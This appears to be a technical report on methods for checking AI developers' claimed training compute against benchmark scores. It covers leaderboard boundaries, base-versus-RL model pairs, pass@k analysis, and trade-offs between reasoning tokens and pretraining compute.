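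A 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10^24 FLOP, so the figures for 13-billion-parameter models provide a rough check on the table. The two agree well on MMLU-Pro, at 52% for the 13-billion-parameter models and 56.3% in the table, but on MATH Level 5 they are 94% and 53.9%. The table's mathematics figure comes from a fit to models of all dates, and models trained with recent methods score far higher. A MATH Level 5 score of 90% is therefore mainly evidence that a model is new. The GPQA boundary barely moved over the same leaderboard periods, so newer methods are less likely to explain a score above it. Mathematics scores are also a poor guide to compute among the most advanced models. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to public data on those models, GPQA Diamond scores clearly rose with compute, but MATH Level 5 and mock AIME scores did not.

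The investigator needs the boundary's slope to judge the size of the GPQA excess. If the boundary rose as fast as Epoch AI's average line, by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a score of 50% would be normal for a top model with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The true slope could easily be different, so this is only a rough guide to how much compute the developer might be hiding.

By construction, about 2% of models with honest compute claims exceed the boundary, or up to 4% if the boundary has drifted as much as it did between periods. An investigator who accuses a developer after a breach on any of the four stable benchmarks will accuse at most 8% of honest developers at the 2% rate, and at most 16% at the 4% rate. Requiring breaches on two benchmarks lowers the risk of a false accusation.

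These rates apply to the models on the leaderboard, though, many of which are amateur variations on small base models. In the last period alone, 197 used Llama 3 8B as their base. A well-funded company's main model is much more likely to be near the top of the range, so its risk of a false alarm is probably well above 2%.

Deliberately training on the benchmark can also push a model's score above the boundary. One derivative of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, whose name, "Benchmaxx", suggests this kind of training, scored 83% on BBH, while the next-best model on the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate why, but note that others usually reproduce a real improvement. If the suspect model's weights are public, the investigator can check the scores of many derivatives. A group of derivatives above the boundary is much better evidence of hidden pretraining than a single outlier.

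The test also misses large understatements of compute when developers use that compute badly. In Epoch AI's late-2024 runs, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B scored 42% on GPQA Diamond with an estimated 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored lower with slightly more compute. If their developers had claimed 10^24 FLOP, both models would have passed. Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 45% with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would have failed with the same claim, but by less than 3 points.

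The upper boundary on benchmark scores can't expose overstated compute. Suppose a developer spends 10^24 FLOP, claims 10^25, and gets 35% on GPQA. The boundary is at least as high at 10^25 as at 10^24, so the model is well below it, like 98% of honest models. Detecting the false claim would require a lower boundary that nearly every honest model exceeds. But the fitting method gives weak models almost no weight, and a low score is poor evidence of a lie anyway.

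These comparisons work only if the investigator follows the leaderboard's procedure exactly. The leaderboard's software grades multiple-choice tests such as GPQA by checking which option the model rates as most probable, so the model cannot reason in writing first. Epoch AI's prompt for GPQA Diamond asks the model to think step by step. This difference probably explains much of why the GPQA boundary did not move while o1 scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o. Comparing a developer's advertised GPQA score, earned with long reasoning, with the 42.4% boundary would wrongly flag almost every reasoning model.

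One organisation can report very different scores for the same model. Epoch AI lists o1-preview at 70% on GPQA Diamond in one table and 50% in another, although the two tables agree to within 2 points on six other models. On the pooled line, a 20-point gap corresponds to a 46-fold difference in compute.

The boundary is least reliable above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, where regulators most need it. The largest base models with at least ten derivatives on the leaderboard were Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, at about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under that threshold. Most developers of larger models keep their weights private and their compute secret. Those closed models may also be trained with better recipes than the open ones that set the boundary. When Epoch AI compared open and closed models, o1 led the best downloadable model, Phi-4, by 20 points on GPQA Diamond and 29 on MATH Level 5.

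An investigator can keep the boundary current without testing every model. Zhang and colleagues found that testing a well-chosen subset gave nearly the same curves with about 20% of the computation, and with as little as 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

### Why reference models now age faster

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies Ho and colleagues' method to a changing set of benchmarks, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI took the models that set a new record on release and fitted one straight line to the ordinary models and another to the reasoning models. Scores rose by 6 points a year among the ordinary models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and by 14 points a year among the reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The reasoning line also started nearly 5 points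 higher, or about nine months of progress at the ordinary models' pace.

A one-year-old reference model is therefore much further behind than it used to be. For example, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were released less than six months apart, but they have abilities of 2.09 and 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' original scale. The average Llama slope converts that difference into 28 times more pretraining compute for GPT-5, although GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

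Reasoning probably caused much of the acceleration, but the evidence is not conclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend on four measures of ability. On three of them, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later results best, though several accelerating curves did nearly as well. All three measures emphasize mathematics and programming. The fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI points out that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months, so a trend over time can't separate their effects.

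The acceleration also seems to predate reasoning models. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so the exact date is unreliable.

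Release date confounds every comparison in this section, because a line fitted to score against compute across a mixed set of models attributes some of the gains from newer methods to compute. Ho and colleagues reduced the problem by taking their slopes from within the Llama families. They used each slope to estimate how quickly better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given ability, and the estimates ranged from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction every year. If there was no reduction, a year-old reference model gives a fair estimate of an honest developer's compute, but if the reduction was 50-fold, it makes the developer's figure look 50 times too low.

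## What the same model scores before and after reinforcement learning

An investigator can control for release date by testing the same pretrained model before and after post-training. Some developers publish both a base model and the reasoning model built on it. The two share pretraining compute and architecture, so the difference in their scores is what post-training added. With enough such pairs, an investigator might estimate how much post-training added to the scores of a closed model whose base nobody outside the company has tested.

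### Published pairs

The cleanest before-and-after comparison comes from DeepSeek, which ran RL directly on DeepSeek-V3-Base without first fine-tuning it on example answers. This produced R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. V3-Base has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the RL run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, and rewarded only a correct final answer and the required format. By the usual counting rule, the run used less than 3% as much compute as pretraining, even if every answer reached the maximum length. That is far below the roughly 20% that Epoch AI estimated for R1. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% before RL to 77.9% after. Some accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025),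 give the later score as 71.0%, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper.

Some of that gain comes from longer answers. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both the score and the typical answer length jumped. Taking a vote among several answers raised the score to 86.7% without any further training.

The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also tests other companies' models, as base models and as finished reasoning models. Its base-model tests don't include GPQA or PopQA (a set of short factual questions), so the table gives only the reasoning models' scores on those two benchmarks. The DeepSeek row uses DeepSeek's own tests. All figures are percentages.

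| Base model and its reasoning version | Mathematics, before → after | BBH, before → after | Science, after | Facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero | AIME 2024: 15.6 → 77.9 | – | GPQA Diamond: 75.8 | SimpleQA: 30.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Think | MATH: 40.0 → 95.1 | 63.5 → 86.6 | GPQA: 46.2 | PopQA: 23.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Think | MATH: 43.8 → 96.1 | 77.6 → 89.8 | GPQA: 58.1 | PopQA: 31.9 |
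| Qwen3-8B | MATH: 51.6 → 95.1 | 76.5 → 84.4 | GPQA: 57.7 | PopQA: 24.3 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | MATH: 4.5 → 94.4 | 77.0 → 86.2 | GPQA: 56.2 | PopQA: 17.9 |

The 90-point gain for Nemotron Nano, an Nvidia model, is almost certainly an artefact. The same base model scored 82% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, so it could do some mathematics and probably failed to give its MATH answers in the expected form. Base models are trained to continue text rather than answer questions, so their scores are very sensitive to the prompt. Qwen3-8B's base model, for example, scored 51.6% on MATH in the Olmo team's tests and 76.0% in another group's tests on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH questions.

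The score after reinforcement learning also depends on the test set-up. Nvidia's newer *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 89% on AIME 2025 without tools and 99% with them, though tools added only 2 points on GPQA.

### How much of the gain is RL

Most developers do more than RL between the two checkpoints. The Allen Institute fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reasoning examples written largely by two stronger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. It then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally ran RL. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 95.6% on MATH after the first of these stages and 96.1% after the last, so nearly all of its 52-point gain came from fine-tuning on the reasoning examples. Its GPQA score rose from 55.7% to 58.1% over the same stages, but that score typically varies by about 1.5 points between runs of the same model.

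Generating that kind of material takes a lot of compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the synthetic data for Olmo 3's post-training at about 4.9 million GPU-hours. According to the Olmo team's account of its schedule, the main pretraining run of the 32B model took just under a million. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the data generation ran on older AMD chips and served more than one model.

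Continuing the same RL run isolates the effect of RL much better. Olmo 3 Think 32B had 750 RL steps. After releasing it, the team continued to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. This took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly 12% of the pretraining total. Scores rose by 3.8 points on AIME 2024, 5.6 on AIME 2025, and 20 on a test of following precise instructions. They fell by 1.4 points on GPQA and 1.0 on PopQA. The scores had not levelled off when the team ran out of compute.

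RL can also improve skills that it did not directly train. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) compares a model with five RL-trained versions, using the same tasks, software and settings for all of them. One version, trained only on single requests, gained 8.3 points on a benchmark of long conversations. An investigator therefore can't assume that RL left a benchmark score unchanged just because the developer's RL tasks look different from the benchmark.

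### Does RL create ability or draw it out?

Researchers disagree about why scores rise after RL. RL may mostly make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, or it may teach the model solutions it could not have found before. If RL only draws out what the model learned in pretraining, then pretraining limits what the model can do, and a test that measured that limit could help check claims about pretraining compute without accounting for RL.

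The usual tool is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving one question and a 1% chance of solving another. Its pass@1 is 5.5%. In 256 attempts it almost certainly solves the first question and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is about 96%. Now suppose RL raises the first chance to 90% and reduces the second to zero. Pass@1, the usual measure, rises to 45%, but pass@256 drops to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second question.

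*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The RL-trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models caught up and then overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model could.

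Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved seven such AIME problems. Six of these were clear cases, and in five of the six, at least one line of reasoning was sound.

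By contrast, a model distilled by training on R1's outputs beat its base model at every k, so it could solve problems that the base model did not solve even with many attempts.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, extended the comparison to 256 attempts on newer models. They ran RL on two Qwen3 base models from Alibaba, with no fine-tuning first, and tested them on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. These are the percentages solved:

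| Attempts (k) | Qwen3-4B base | Qwen3-4B after RL | Qwen3-8B base | Qwen3-8B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

On a single attempt, the small model after RL is indistinguishable from the base model twice its size. At 256 attempts, the gain from RL is gone and the larger model is about 7 points ahead. An investigator could therefore ask a closed model each question 256 times and compare its pass@256 with that of base models, which would remove much of RL's contribution. With 120 problems and answers of about 6,500 tokens, this would take about 200 million tokens. But 120 problems are too few for a precise comparison. In the same experiment, the confidence interval for a 5.9-point difference included zero. The method would also fail if the developer had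 used a teacher model, according to Yue and colleagues' results.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues let the 4B base model write the answer and substituted the RL model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the tokens. This recovered 90.5% of the RL gain on single attempts. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the RL model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. These results fit the idea that RL mostly steers abilities the base model already has. But a few early tokens affect everything that follows, and the combined model's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

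### The case for new abilities

The strongest evidence against a fixed ceiling comes from Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints, and post-trained each one in several ways. When they ran RL straight after pretraining, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions first, RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. They conclude that fine-tuning narrows the range of answers, and that earlier studies wrongly attributed this to RL. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also ran RL directly on base models for their mathematics tests and still saw the base models catch up. They used much larger k, though, so the crossover may occur beyond k = 32. The same caveat applies to *Toward Scientific Reasoning in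 LLMs* (2025), in which RL-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept their lead on science questions up to k = 16.

In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could measure the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The two effects partly cancelled out, and pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model.

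In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of RL depends on the state of the base model. A model may have all the separate skills a task needs and still rarely combine them into a full solution. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions separately, and RL then taught them to apply one after the other. In Qu's own tests on three small models, RL failed when the model never produced a complete solution during training, even though it could carry out each step. A modest amount of training on complete solutions fixed this.

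Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain why rare solutions are hard to promote. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength β, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

After training, an answer that the base model gives once in 1,000 attempts becomes more likely than one it gives half the time only if its reward is higher by more than 6.2β. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Li and Liu say that training draws out ability when it makes answers already within practical reach more likely, and creates ability when it brings new answers within reach, for example through search or tools. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that, in the worst case, improving much on the base model may take an exponentially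 large number of scored answers.

With modest amounts of RL, pretraining seems to largely determine which math problems a model can solve in hundreds of attempts, though it doesn't set an absolute limit. Nobody has published the equivalent test for models whose RL used as much compute as their pretraining.

### Can the base model predict the gain?

An investigator could correct for the gain from RL if it depended in a known way on the base model. The base model's scores predict average scores after RL quite well. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it.

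Predicting gains from a base model's results works much less well for individual problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) studied 18 post-training runs on two small base models, with up to 1,532 competition problems. Separate runs on the same base model largely improved the same rarely solved problems. But the base model's success rate and similar signals available before training explained only 0.30 and 0.24 of the explainable variation. The two base models also improved on quite different problems, so the pattern of gains depends more on the base model than on the test.

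The chess study covers the widest range of pretraining. Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, with 11 compute budgets from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, and ran RL on checkpoints from four of the sizes. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Model size mattered less. The pattern did not hold on easy puzzles, where the better models already scored close to full marks.

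Bansal and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their 4-billion-parameter model gained no more from RL than their 1-billion-parameter model. But both had seen the same 50 billion tokens, and in the chess study the number of tokens mattered most. When Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining, its gain from RL on competition mathematics grew substantially. The extra text added only a fifth more compute, so its content, which a FLOP total doesn't reflect, must have mattered a great deal.

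So no single allowance for RL suits every model. If gains grow with pretraining, an allowance measured on small open models is too low for a large closed one. The investigator would then overestimate the closed model's pretraining compute and might accuse an honest developer.

### Turning pairs into a calibration

The simplest calibration has four steps:

1. Collect the gains from base model to reasoning model on one benchmark.
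2. Take the smallest and the largest gain.
3. Subtract each from the closed model's score, which gives a range of possible base-model scores.
4. Convert that range into compute with the slope for the benchmark.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues' three pairs of models on MATH-500 look promising for comparing scores before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The same RL recipe added 13.3 points to Qwen3-4B, 13.3 to Qwen3-8B and 13.1 to Llama-3.2-3B, although the base models' scores ranged from 46% to 76%.

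The gains in the Olmo team's tests are far larger, up to 55 points even excluding Nemotron Nano. For a closed model that scores 90%, gains of 13 to 55 points imply a base-model score between 35% and 77%. On Epoch AI's slope for the hardest MATH questions, 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, that range corresponds to about a 300-fold difference in compute. Much of the spread in gains comes from differences in base-model scores between the two sets of tests. Qwen3-8B gained 43.5 points in one set and 13.3 in the other, and its different base-model scores account for 24 of the 30 points between those gains.

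The range narrows to about fivefold if we leave out Nemotron Nano and use only pairs in which one team tested both models the same way, but this is misleading because every reasoning model in the table scored 94–96% on MATH, whatever its base model had scored. The final score therefore contains almost no information about pretraining, and subtracting a gain from it can't recover that information.

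Another option is to compare finished reasoning models with each other. The two Olmo 3 Think models had similar post-training, and by the usual counting rule the 32B model used about 4.2 times as much pretraining compute as the 7B model. Their scores give a rough slope of score against pretraining compute for each benchmark. Olmo 3.1 shows how extra RL affects the comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which is the same size as the larger Olmo model but was trained on about six times as many tokens, can serve as a test case.

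| Benchmark | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B | Points per tenfold compute | Olmo 3.1 32B (more RL) | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.1 | 96.1 | 1.6 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 71.6 | 76.8 | 8 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| GPQA | 46.2 | 58.1 | 19 | 56.7 | 67.3 |

With Olmo 3 32B as the reference, the GPQA gap of 9.2 points implies that Qwen3 32B used about 3 times as much pretraining compute, and AIME gives about the same estimate. The true ratio is about 6. When the reference is Olmo 3.1, which had a few more weeks of RL, GPQA gives 3.6, but AIME gives almost exactly 1. The extra RL hid the pretraining difference in the mathematics score but hardly changed the science score.

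A slope drawn through two models is very rough, and GPQA's run-to-run variation alone could shift it by several points. The error is still small compared with the 300-fold range from subtracting gains. The slope method depends on having reference models of similar recipe and age, tested with the same procedure.

### Why closed models may not fit

The open before-and-after pairs had much less RL than some companies now use. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used the checkpoint of their 4B model from step 460 of its RL run, which scored best on held-out problems, and capped answers at 8,192 tokens. Even Olmo 3.1's extended RL run used only about an eighth as much chip time as pretraining, whereas xAI reportedly used as much compute for Grok 4's RL as for its pretraining.

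The post-training recipe can affect a model's score more than the base model does. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used RL to raise the Qwen3-8B base model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.0% to 26.7%. Alibaba's own reasoning version of the same model scored 74.0% in the Olmo team's tests, which allowed answers four times as long. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the small Qwen3 models' strong knowledge scores mainly to distillation from Alibaba's largest one. The same pretraining run can therefore lead to a gain of about 7 points or 54, and outsiders usually can't tell which kind of recipe a closed model had.

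Base models may also have trained on reasoning data before RL begins. DeepSeek says that V3-Base's web text included many answers generated by OpenAI's models and plenty of worked reasoning, although it did not add synthetic data on purpose. R1-Zero's RL therefore had good material to build on. The Allen Institute deliberately included reasoning traces in "midtraining", a short stage between pretraining and post-training. With less than 4% more tokens, it raised the 32B base model's MATH score from 26.7% to 46.9%. On Epoch AI's slope, that gain would correspond to a fifteenfold increase in compute.

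A regulator that can demand checkpoints could test the closed model's base directly instead of estimating the gain from reinforcement learning. But if the model went through a midtraining stage like Olmo's, its base would already score too high for its compute. The regulator would then need the checkpoint from before that stage, and reference models tested at the same point. The Allen Institute publishes that checkpoint for Olmo 3.

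## How much extra thinking substitutes for pretraining compute

Investigators who can't obtain a company's checkpoints can still control how much the finished model writes before it answers. Longer reasoning usually raises the score, so a small model that thinks for a long time can match a larger one that answers quickly. If investigators knew how much pretraining compute a given amount of thinking replaces, they could correct a score for the number of tokens the model used to reach it.

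### The first exchange rates

The best-known early estimate comes from *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for Epoch AI. Its rule of thumb was that a developer can cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference.

The rate depends on the technique, according to figures reprinted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. If a model samples many answers and picking the right one is hard, cutting training compute by a factor of ten takes about 28 times more inference compute. If checking is easy, as when a program can run tests on code, the trade can go much further, up to a thousandfold cut in training compute for a millionfold increase in inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for chain of thought, the written-out reasoning that o1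 and its successors rely on.

Toby Ord expresses the same evidence the other way round in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Ten times more inference compute often improves performance as much as about 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute. Ord also cites a 2021 study by Jones, so the idea of an exchange rate between the two is older than the Epoch AI report.

If saving one order of magnitude of pretraining takes α orders of inference, then

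equivalent pretraining factor = (factor of extra inference)^(1/α)

Ten times more thinking is equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute if α = 1, and to about three times more if α = 2.

### An estimate for reasoning models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measured how much extra thinking substitutes for pretraining compute, using a set of models that includes reasoning models. The work came out of a fellowship at MIRI, an AI safety organisation that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Such a ban would achieve little if long reasoning could replace pretraining without limit.

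The data combine scores and output-token counts from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, with Epoch AI's compute estimates. The benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, a test of reasoning over long documents, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by number of tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band, then repeated this separately for models with different amounts of training compute.

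In every half-year period of model releases, scores rose with tokens and then levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. When Ruiloba Portilla plotted training compute against tokens, the points with similar scores formed rough L-shapes. Near the corner of the L, a developer can trade one input for the other. Along one arm, the model has too little training to reach the score with any amount of thinking, and along the other, more training no longer makes up for too little thinking. On the long-document test, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP to reach the same score.

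The headline figure comes from GPQA Diamond, where models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million output tokens to score 70%, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. That is a 14.4-fold difference, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla, however, reports it as 1.4 orders of magnitude and notes that this agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson.

The simplest explanation is a slip, since it is easy to turn a ratio of 14 into "1.4 orders". The compute bands may also be responsible, because each is half an order of magnitude wide and the average compute of the two groups of models need not differ by exactly a factor of ten. If it differed by 0.83 orders, 1.16 orders of tokens would work out at 1.4 per order of training compute, but Ruiloba Portilla doesn't mention such an adjustment. For an investigator the difference is modest, because ten times more tokens would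 be equivalent to about 7 times more pretraining compute at the lower rate and about 5 times more at the higher one.

More importantly, the figure probably compares large ordinary models with smaller reasoning models, so some of the apparent effect of thinking comes from RL. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the larger models used at most about 560 tokens per question, the length of a short worked solution, and the smaller ones used at most about 8,000, which is typical of a reasoning model. For thinking alone, Epoch AI's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show a threefold gain from 10 to 20 times the tokens, which implies an α between 2 and 3.

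Token counts also overstate the extra compute a smaller model uses, because it spends fewer FLOP on each token. If a tenfold cut in training compute comes equally from fewer parameters and fewer training tokens, the smaller model has about 3.2 times fewer parameters. When it writes 14.4 times as many tokens as the larger model, it uses only about 4.6 times as much compute. Villalobos and Atkinson counted compute rather than tokens, so the agreement between the two estimates is partly luck. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise stand-in for inference compute, and that most closed models' training figures are themselves estimates.

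### Two models from the same developer

A cleaner comparison uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download on the same day in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train and the smaller almost ten times fewer. Epoch AI's estimates are 4.94 × 10^24 and 5.49 × 10^23 FLOP, a ratio of nine. OpenAI used similar RL methods for both and trained both to reason at low, medium or high effort. These are their scores without tools, in per cent:

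| Benchmark | Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 20b | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 120b | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 20b | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 120b | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| HLE | 20b | 4.2 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| HLE | 120b | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 |

On GPQA Diamond, the small model at medium effort nearly matches the large one at low effort, scoring 66.0% to the large model's 67.1% with one-ninth the training compute. On AIME, the small model at medium effort scores 22 points higher than the large one at low effort.

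The effort level that best separates the two models also depends on the benchmark. On AIME, the large model's lead shrinks from 13 points at low effort to less than 1 at high effort, where both models score close to full marks. On HLE, the lead grows from 1 point to 4. On GPQA Diamond, it stays between 7 and 10.

Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each model's score rose per tenfold increase in tokens across a wider set of benchmarks. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the large model gained 5.15 times as much as the small one. On tau2-bench, a customer service simulation, the small model gained more. In general, the large model's advantage was greater on harder benchmarks. These slopes are rough because each rests on only two points. Artificial Analysis lists gpt-oss-20b only at low and high effort, so its data can't show whether the slope changes in between.

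### Whether larger models need fewer tokens

According to Ruiloba Portilla, the clearest pattern in the data is that models with more training compute reach the same score with fewer tokens. But larger models don't seem to simply write shorter solutions, so an investigator probably can't judge a model's size from solution length alone.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They used four tasks whose difficulty they could set exactly: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, finding whether a string contains an even number of ones, and looking up an item in a list. For each task they generated 100 problems at each length n, from 2 items to 500. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly as

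p(n) = floor + (start − floor) × exp(−n ÷ ν)

where ν is the length scale over which performance decays. A model with a larger ν can handle longer problems. On addition, ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest, growing as the number of parameters to the power 0.69 (95% credible interval 0.53 to 0.85). Doubling the parameters therefore raised ν by about 60%.

Correct answers also got longer as problems got longer, but their length hardly changed with model size. On the lookup task, the exponent linking answer length to parameters was −0.03, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.25. This is compatible with Ruiloba Portilla's result, because a larger model can reach a given average score with fewer tokens by solving more of the questions, even if its solution to each question is no shorter.

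In the five models that Laber and colleagues tested, the decay scale ν looks like a surprisingly precise measure of size. On addition, a model's ν typically differed from the fitted curve by about 20%, which corresponds to an error of roughly a third in the number of parameters. But all five models learned from the same teacher, and the researchers caution that the result may not carry over to other families and that the five started from different base models. A developer could also drill a model on addition at almost no cost. And pretraining compute depends as much on the number of pretraining tokens as on the number of parameters.

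### Checking a claim with a curve

An investigator who wants to use these curves should request or measure the suspect model's scores at several fixed token budgets and compare them with the curves of models whose compute is known. Published scores rarely allow this. For instance, Epoch AI's capabilities index uses each model's highest score across all effort settings.

Scores at the low end of the curve, where outputs are shortest, should be the most informative about pretraining. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL helps largely by teaching a model to use longer outputs productively, so a lead that comes from RL should shrink when outputs are short. It won't disappear, though, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with thinking switched off shows.

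The gpt-oss models allow a test with a known answer. Suppose OpenAI had claimed that gpt-oss-120b took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as gpt-oss-20b. An investigator checks the claim using gpt-oss-20b as the reference model and Epoch AI's older slope for GPQA Diamond, which is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Effort | Lead over gpt-oss-20b | Implied compute |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 points | 7 times the claim |
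| Medium | 7.1 points | 4 times the claim |
| High | 8.6 points | 5 times the claim |

The estimates from all three settings show that the claim is false, but they are all below the true ratio of nine. Using the 19-point slope from the Olmo 3 pair would lower them to between 2.4 and 3.5.

The investigator could have missed the lie by comparing single scores without knowing the effort levels. The large model scores 67.1% at low effort, below the small model's 71.5% at high effort, so that comparison would have raised no suspicion. Comparing the models on AIME at high effort would not have exposed the lie either, because their scores differ by only 0.8 points.

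This comparison is unusually easy because the models share a developer, a release date and nearly the same recipe. Models from different developers have differed by 14 points on GPQA Diamond even when their compute was the same and accurately reported. A 10-point lead over a rival's model, even if it held at every thinking budget, would justify asking the developer questions but not accusing it of misreporting compute.

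### Setting the budget

Effort settings control length only roughly, because two models at "medium" effort may write very different amounts. The investigator should plot scores against the tokens actually used, as OpenAI does for gpt-oss, and needs a token count she can trust.

Researchers can control the length of reasoning exactly in models they can download. *LLM Complexity* (2026), for example, has a model write one reasoning trace of up to 16,000 tokens, cuts that trace at each budget from 1,000 tokens upwards, and asks for an answer from the part that remains. It uses the same trace throughout so that differences between budgets come from length and not from luck in sampling.

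Closed models offer only effort settings and a cap on output. Under a tight cap, a reasoning model may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Qwen3 4B scores 55.9% on graduate-level science questions with thinking on and 41.7% with it off. But *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports cases in which a model does better without thinking at matched small budgets. The investigator should therefore test both modes at each low budget and keep the better score, for both the suspect and the reference models.

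### What a plateau reveals

If models with more pretraining levelled off at a higher score or after more thinking tokens, the plateau would be a second signal of pretraining compute. The score at the plateau is more promising than the token count, because Ruiloba Portilla concludes that it is unclear how training compute affects the point at which extra tokens stop helping.

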